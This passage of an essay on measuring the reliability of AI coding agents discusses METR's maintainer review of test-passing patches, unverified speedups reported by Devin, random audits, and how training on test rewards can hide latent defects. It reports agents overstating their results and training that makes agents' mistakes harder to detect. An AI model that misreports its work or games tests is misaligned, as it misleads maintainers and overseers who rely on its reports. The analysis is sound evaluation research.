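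Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that tests taken from real PRs can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular solution.

An experienced maintainer can consider things that tests don't cover. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-generated PRs without knowing who or what wrote them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to decide whether an agent has solved a real problem. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed those tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

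To measure that inconsistency, METR also showed the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by that figure. The agents' pass rate on the tests exceeded their acceptance rate by 34.9 percentage points before this adjustment and by 24.2 points after it.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the maintainers had caught defects that the tests missed and that might otherwise have escaped. Others had poor style or didn't follow the project's conventions, which may make future work harder but doesn't mean the code will fail.

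The results don't show that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Human contributors can normally respond to comments, but the agents had only one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old.

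METR's study showed that tests and maintainers disagree about patches. Its main limitation for judging reliability is that nobody tracked the patches afterwards, so we don't know which of the two better predicts defects a year later. Maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted, so one maintainer's opinion is a noisy measure.

Merging is even weaker evidence, since maintainers may accept a change without checking what it does. In one case from *Merged, Not Measured*, Devin reported that it had cut a calculation in the scheduling software Cal.com from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged the change just over an hour later, and nobody in the discussion reported repeating the measurement.

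The researchers re-ran 30 merged changes of this kind. Eighteen delivered the speedup the agent had claimed, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no clear gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Some of those differences may be harmless, but such changes could turn out to be latent defects.

### What a good substitute would have to show

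To test a substitute measure, researchers could record it when each change merges, wait a year or two, and see whether it predicted the defects that people found. It would have to predict defects among changes of the same age and similar difficulty. Otherwise it might only identify difficult tasks, which have more defects whichever agent does them.

An early measure of reliability must also rank agents correctly, which is harder than identifying risky changes. Suppose two agents attempt the same 1,000 tasks, and a team merges only the changes that pass its tests. The first agent passes 600, of which 4% contain a latent defect, and the second passes 900, of which 6% do. If passing changes are much safer than failing ones for both agents, the tests are useful for deciding what to merge. But a team that chose the agent with the higher pass rate would merge 54 defective changes instead of 24,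 and a higher share of its merged changes would be defective.

Model turnover also complicates this research, because by the time anyone has shown that a substitute worked for one model, the company will be using another. Researchers would have to check whether the relationship holds across several successive models, and keep checking as new ones arrive.

Random audits avoid much of this difficulty because auditors look for the defects directly. If auditors find 60% of defects, F in the formula is 0.6 as soon as they finish. Auditing 133 changes without finding a defect then gives a limit of 3.75%, the same as watching 1,000 changes for a month. At two hours each, the audits would take 266 hours. The main risk is that auditors find the obvious defects that would surface quickly and miss those that surface slowly, in which case F for the slow defects is much lower than 0.6.

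### Training on signals that arrive before the defects

Companies often train coding agents by rewarding them for passing tests. Test results arrive within minutes, but a latent defect may take a year to surface, so an agent can receive a full reward for code that contains one. This training can improve agents while also making their remaining mistakes harder to find.

Suppose an agent makes 800 changes to programs that import customers' orders. The programs should ask for a correction when an order has a missing field, but some of the agent's versions crash and others silently drop the order. The agent's developer then trains it on tasks where the tests fail if a program crashes but don't check whether any orders are missing. Suppose this training eliminates the crashes and doesn't change the ratio between the other two outcomes. Half of the crashes would surface within a month, but only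 one in 20 of the dropped orders would.

| | Correct | Crashes | Silently drops orders | Defects noticed in first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 560 | 160 | 80 | 84 |
| After training | 700 | 0 | 100 | 5 |

The training reduced the number of defective changes from 240 to 100. But the number noticed in the first month fell from 84 to five, so the agent would appear 17 times as reliable when it was only 2.4 times as reliable. F, the fraction of defective changes noticed in the first month, fell from 0.35 to 0.05. A team that used the old value of F would estimate about 14 defective changes instead of 100.

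METR's results contain a possible sign of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. That could be because more patches reached the maintainers, and METR didn't study how Anthropic had trained either model. The success rate measured by tests also rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the rate measured by maintainers' judgments, but METR considers this weak evidence because the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when the analysis included only the leading models.

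Training agents on maintainers' decisions instead of tests would reward more of what matters. But it could also teach them to write code that looks right to a maintainer in a ten-minute review, and it still wouldn't penalize defects that are hard to spot in review.

Developers could also use late evidence in training. Cabral and colleagues' prediction program first learns from a change labeled clean, then learns from it again labeled defective if someone later finds a mistake. A company could likewise turn each defect that surfaces into a test for its next model, much as Patel, Liao and colleagues built a benchmark from old defects. The next model would then get immediate feedback on mistakes that took months to find the first time. But once a model has been trained on those defects, its score on them no longer fairly measures how often it makes other mistakes. The company would need to keep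 some defects out of training and continue to audit new changes, without using those changes to train the model it is judging.
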